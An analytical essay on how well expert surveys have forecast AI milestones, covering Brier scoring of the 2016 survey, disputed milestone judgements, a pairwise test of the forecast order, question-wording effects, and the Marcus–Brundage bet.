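The Brier score is the usual way to score probability forecasts. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. We subtract the forecast probability from the outcome, square the difference, and average the squares over all forecasts. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

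Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a robot will win a certain table tennis match and a 30% chance that another robot will fold a shirt. The first robot wins and the second fails. The squared differences are (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09, so the score is their average, 0.065. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens, because the difference is always 0.5. A confident mistake scores much worse. For example, a 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens.

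A forecaster can score below 0.25 without any idea which events will happen. If three events in ten happen, a person who says 30% every time scores 0.21.

### How the 2016 survey scored

In February 2023 a researcher scored the 2016 survey's forecasts for all 32 milestones. The respondents had predicted when each task would become feasible, which outsiders can't observe. The researcher therefore allowed laboratories a year to turn a feasible task into a public result, and looked at what the respondents had expected to be feasible within five and a half years of the survey.

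By this standard, machines had reached 10 of the 32 milestones. The scorer was 90% confident that the true number lay between 7 and 15, and estimated that the respondents had expected about 9. The Brier score was 0.21.

The score uses only half the survey, in which people named the years by which a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The scorer rounded down to the last of these levels reached, or up to 10% if a task hadn't reached even that. A task with a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after ten therefore counted as 10%. The published figures fall into three groups:

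| Probability used | Milestones | Reached by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

Six successes out of 24 is a lot for forecasts of 10%, but many of the forecasts were higher before rounding. The scorer thinks the rounding penalised the respondents unfairly, and concluded that they had done fairly well. Their score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to happen sooner by the same factor (0.29).

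The scorer also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random, which gave a score of 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the respondents knew which areas would advance fastest. But that was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Someone who expected 9 successes out of 32, and so gave every milestone a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, which is a harder score to beat. The respondents were about right on how many milestones machines would reach, but their separate forecasts for each one hardly improved the score.

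One reason may be that people like round numbers. In the half of the survey that the scorer used, 15 of the 32 tasks had a median of exactly ten years. These included writing simple Python programs, which the scorer judged that machines could do by 2023, and assembling any LEGO set, which the scorer judged they could not. Overall, AI seemed to the scorer to have advanced faster than expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

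### One milestone can change the verdict

The scorer first published a result of 0.19, then changed two judgements after reading the comments. The first moved StarCraft from reached to not reached, which did not affect the result because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The rise to 0.21 came from the second, accepting that a machine could explain its choice of moves in any game that machines play well.

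The evidence for that change was thin. The scorer had played Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well, and had asked it to imagine another program playing an Atari game and describe what that program was doing. A fluent account of an imaginary game doesn't show that a machine can explain a real one. A commenter who played chess with ChatGPT also got good explanations, until it began making impossible moves.

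Changing a milestone from "not reached" to "reached" adds 0.025 to the score if its forecast was 10%. The scorer later agreed with a reader that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could write a good high school history essay, which would have raised the score to 0.24. The scorer counted the Atari milestone as not reached, but Zhang and colleagues counted it as reached in 2020. Accepting both changes would give 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time, so whether the respondents beat that baseline depends on two debatable judgements out of 32.

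Zhang and colleagues compared the number of milestones the forecasts implied would happen by 1 January 2022 with the number they judged had happened. The 2016 answers implied 3.92 milestones, against an actual count of two, poker and Atari. The answers from their own 2019 respondents implied 1.65, against an actual count of one. Both gaps could be due to chance, but a test with so few events would detect only the largest errors.

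### The respondents of 2022

The most serious objection in the comments came from someone working on a similar project who had also found the 2016 respondents well calibrated. The commenter then looked at the 2022 survey, whose respondents still put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached a few months later and at least one that machines had clearly reached before the survey began. The commenter concluded that the 2016 respondents had probably just been lucky.

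Some of the 2016 group's successes depend on ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. If we credit the group for those successes, we can't excuse the 2022 group for missing ChatGPT on the grounds that nobody could have predicted it.

The scorer accepted that many of the 2022 forecasts looked bad, but noted that some had moved in the right direction. The median forecast for answering open-ended factual questions, for example, fell from ten years to about three. Respondents may also have read the tasks more strictly than the scorer did, or known little about tasks outside their speciality. The second explanation is plausible, but it is a weak defence of the forecasts, because people who don't know what machines can already do are badly placed to predict what they will do next.

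### Atari, five years early

*Atari early* (Grace, 2020) shows how much judgement a single milestone can require. The 2016 respondents forecast when a machine would outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. In March 2020, DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in a standard set.

A professional tester set the baseline for at least 49 of the games, but the tester had practised each game for only about two hours, and Grace easily found higher human scores online. The set also included only 57 of the hundreds of Atari games. This didn't worry her much, because other researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a longer list, so the set was unlikely to be unusually easy. She judged it more likely than not that the task had become feasible.

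The respondents had given this a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. Only 19 people answered one version of the question and 20 the other. Both groups gave an even chance within ten years, but their longer-term forecasts differed. People who named years expected a 90% chance within 15 years, while those who named probabilities gave only 60% within 20.

How early Agent57 was also depends on how we combine these answers. The average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50% in early 2025, which makes Agent57 five years early. The method that Zhang and colleagues prefer puts the date in late 2033, which makes it more than 13 years early. Their 2019 respondents answered only five or six months before Agent57 was announced and still expected to wait until 2024.

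### Did the tasks arrive in the forecast order?

The forecast order needs a different test, because it can be right even when all the dates are wrong. One test is to compare the tasks in pairs and count how often the task with the earlier forecast date was achieved first. The small count below is this report's own, and its choice of tasks and dates is open to dispute.

The comparison covers seven tasks from the 2016 survey. It uses the combined medians that Grace and colleagues published, counted from the middle of 2016. "Strict" means meeting the task's wording exactly, and "loose" means coming close enough that many people would accept it.

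| Task | Even chance by | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | Not yet |
| Poker | Early 2020 | July 2019 |
| StarCraft 2 | Mid-2022 | Strict: not yet. Loose: late 2019 |
| Transcribing speech | Early 2024 | September 2022 |
| All Atari games | Early 2025 | March 2020 |
| High school history essay | Early 2026 | February 2023 |
| 5 km race | Early 2028 | Strict: not yet. Loose: April 2026 |

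The poker date is for Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon that beat top professionals but never entered the World Series of Poker, the event named in the question. The transcription date is for OpenAI's Whisper, and the essay date is for the Bing chatbot. In StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server, but Zhang and colleagues note that it didn't beat the very best.

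Angry Birds has had an AI competition since 2012. Its goal, according to Renz's *AIBIRDS*, is for AI to play at least as well as the best humans. Humans were still undefeated in 2017, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. Zhang and colleagues listed the milestone as unachieved in 2022, and nobody seems to have announced a win since.

No robot has run 5 kilometres through a city against the fastest humans, so the race milestone has not been met on a strict reading. On a looser reading, the robot that won Beijing's half marathon has met it, since its average pace would have beaten the 5-kilometre record. The respondents were forecasting feasibility, which favours the looser reading.

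Seven tasks make 21 pairs. If a machine has done only one task in a pair, that task came first. If neither task has been done, the pair is undecided and doesn't count. Respondents expected Angry Birds before poker, for example, but poker came first, so that pair counts as wrong.

| StarCraft | Race | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 10 | 8 | 3 | 56% |
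| Strict | Loose | 10 | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| Loose | Strict | 14 | 6 | 1 | 70% |
| Loose | Loose | 14 | 7 | 0 | 67% |

Guessing the order at random would get half the pairs right on average, so on the strict reading of StarCraft the respondents did little or no better than chance. Accepting the robot runner makes their order less accurate, because they expected the race last and the loose reading puts it ahead of both unfinished games.

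Most of the wrongly ordered pairs involve Angry Birds. Without it, the strict readings give 10 right out of 14, and accepting AlphaStar as well gives 14 out of 15. The same respondents therefore look either nearly perfect or no better than chance, depending largely on how we treat Angry Birds. Each task also appears in six pairs, so the 21 pairs are much weaker evidence than 21 separate tests would be.

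Including other tasks might change the result again. None of the seven is in mathematics, where forecasts changed a lot. The 2019 respondents expected machines to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, 29 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had.

Poker, transcription, Atari and the essay all arrived early, by between half a year and five years. This doesn't show that the respondents were generally too cautious, because Angry Birds is already seven years late and StarCraft is four years late on the strict reading. Also, a task they expected in 2028 could so far have missed its date only by arriving early.

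### Where the errors come from

Some of the apparent error comes from the wording of the tasks. One milestone was for a machine to learn to sort lists of numbers much longer than any seen in training, without being told the form of the solution. The scorer counted it as reached because a new algorithm had sorted up to a billion numbers more than three times as fast as a standard routine, although the milestone was about whether a machine could work out how to sort, not how fast it could do so.

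The Python milestone has a similar problem. It required a system to write a sorting program "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples, but LLMs learn from public code that includes many such programs. The scorer applied the condition only to what the system receives after training. That is a reasonable reading, but a respondent in 2016 may well have imagined a harder task.

People sometimes disagree about what a machine did. Zhang and colleagues write that AlphaStar used video input, as the StarCraft question required, but one commenter says it did not take in the pixels on the screen.

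The form of the question also changes the answer. When asked how long it would be before there was an even chance that a machine could write a top-forty song, the median respondent said ten years, but when asked for the probability within ten years, the median respondent said 27.5% rather than 50%. Across the ten tasks for which the scorer compared the two forms, asking for a probability gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

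For human-level AI, Zhang and colleagues report that asking for years made forecasts 57% shorter. This figure is too high, because their coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale and means 43% shorter. They also acknowledge that the effect would not survive a correction for testing many variables. The form of the question can change the order of tasks as well as their dates. Among people who named years, the median was three years for poker and four for Angry Birds, which reverses their order in the combined results. Using these answers for that one pair would raise the strict count from 10 right to 11.

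A task may also remain undone because no strong team has tried it. Zhang and colleagues note that academic groups, which have less computing power than companies, won the Angry Birds competition in most years. A commenter on the scoring thought the game looked ideal for reinforcement learning, since every shot gets a clear score. The competition's organisers suspect that deep learning is badly suited to the game when the program sees only video. We can't tell which explanation is right until a large laboratory makes a serious attempt.

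The scorer considered four neglected tasks: Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, folding laundry, and Go with human amounts of practice. The scorer's rough guess, which nobody can check, was that leading laboratories would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two of them if they had tried a year earlier. Two successes would have changed the survey's score only if one of them was Go, because the other three tasks counted as 50% forecasts, which receive the same score whether or not the task is achieved.

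Forecasts can also influence events. RoboCup's 2050 date is a goal as well as a forecast, and thousands of people have built football robots because of it. If robots do beat the World Cup winners around 2050, it will be hard to tell whether the organisers predicted the pace of robotics well or whether their goal set that pace. A contest ensures that somebody tries and that the result has a date, but it can't guarantee success. The Angry Birds competition aimed to produce a program that could beat the best human players, and it ran for years without doing so.

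### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published a bet that avoids several of these problems. If AI systems can do at least eight of the ten tasks it lists by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

At these odds, a bettor who cared only about money would take Brundage's side only if he were more than 91% sure of it. The two men say that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not Marcus's. Each has promised to donate his stake even if he wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

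Two of the tasks are close to the abilities in this report:

- **Films:** the machine watches a new mainstream film without reading reviews. It has to follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise the film without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about what the characters want and how that changes.
- **Video games:** the machine learns the basics of almost any new game within minutes or hours, then solves original puzzles in the game's world.

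The forecast for the film task is one of the few dated forecasts that involve reading intentions from video. The bet has no similar task for sport because Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks. They didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable progress in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

A panel of judges that both men accept will decide the result. The judges are to ask whether a task was feasible at modest cost, for example with a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This keeps Brundage from losing just because nobody tried it. Feasibility is again hard to judge, but here the panel is responsible for deciding. Ten separate specialist systems would not count, although some tailoring to each task is allowed.

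Six of the ten items in the bet between Brundage and Marcus require the abilities of ordinary adults or experts. The other four are at the limit of what the best humans can do, such as writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay or making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Even if machines manage all six easier items, Brundage needs two of the hardest four to win. Marcus could therefore win the bet even if machines pass both the film and the video game tests.

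Early forecasts favoured Marcus. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance. On a related question, the site's users put the chance that AI would be able to answer questions about a novel reliably before 2030 at 99%, so they were not sceptical about every item. AI has advanced a great deal since these forecasts were made.

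Marcus has remained doubtful. *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In early 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on well-known benchmarks is not evidence of general intelligence, which requires coping flexibly with new situations. Brundage does not appear to have said publicly how he thinks the bet is going.

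With almost 15 months left, the video game task looks achievable, given GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar game-like puzzles. The film task is harder to judge because the published tests on whole films didn't include the strongest commercial models.

### Are experts now too cautious?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, what they expect from AI. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert in its surveys is substantially underestimating progress.

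*i underestimated ai capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes the same mistake by a forecaster who works at METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete. She published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and about a month later her predictions for software engineering already felt "much too conservative" to her.

This evidence is strong for software, where benchmarks are plentiful and results arrive quickly, but it doesn't justify moving every date earlier. Doing so in 2016 would have made the survey's score worse, and it wouldn't have shown that AI would write essays before it could fold laundry.
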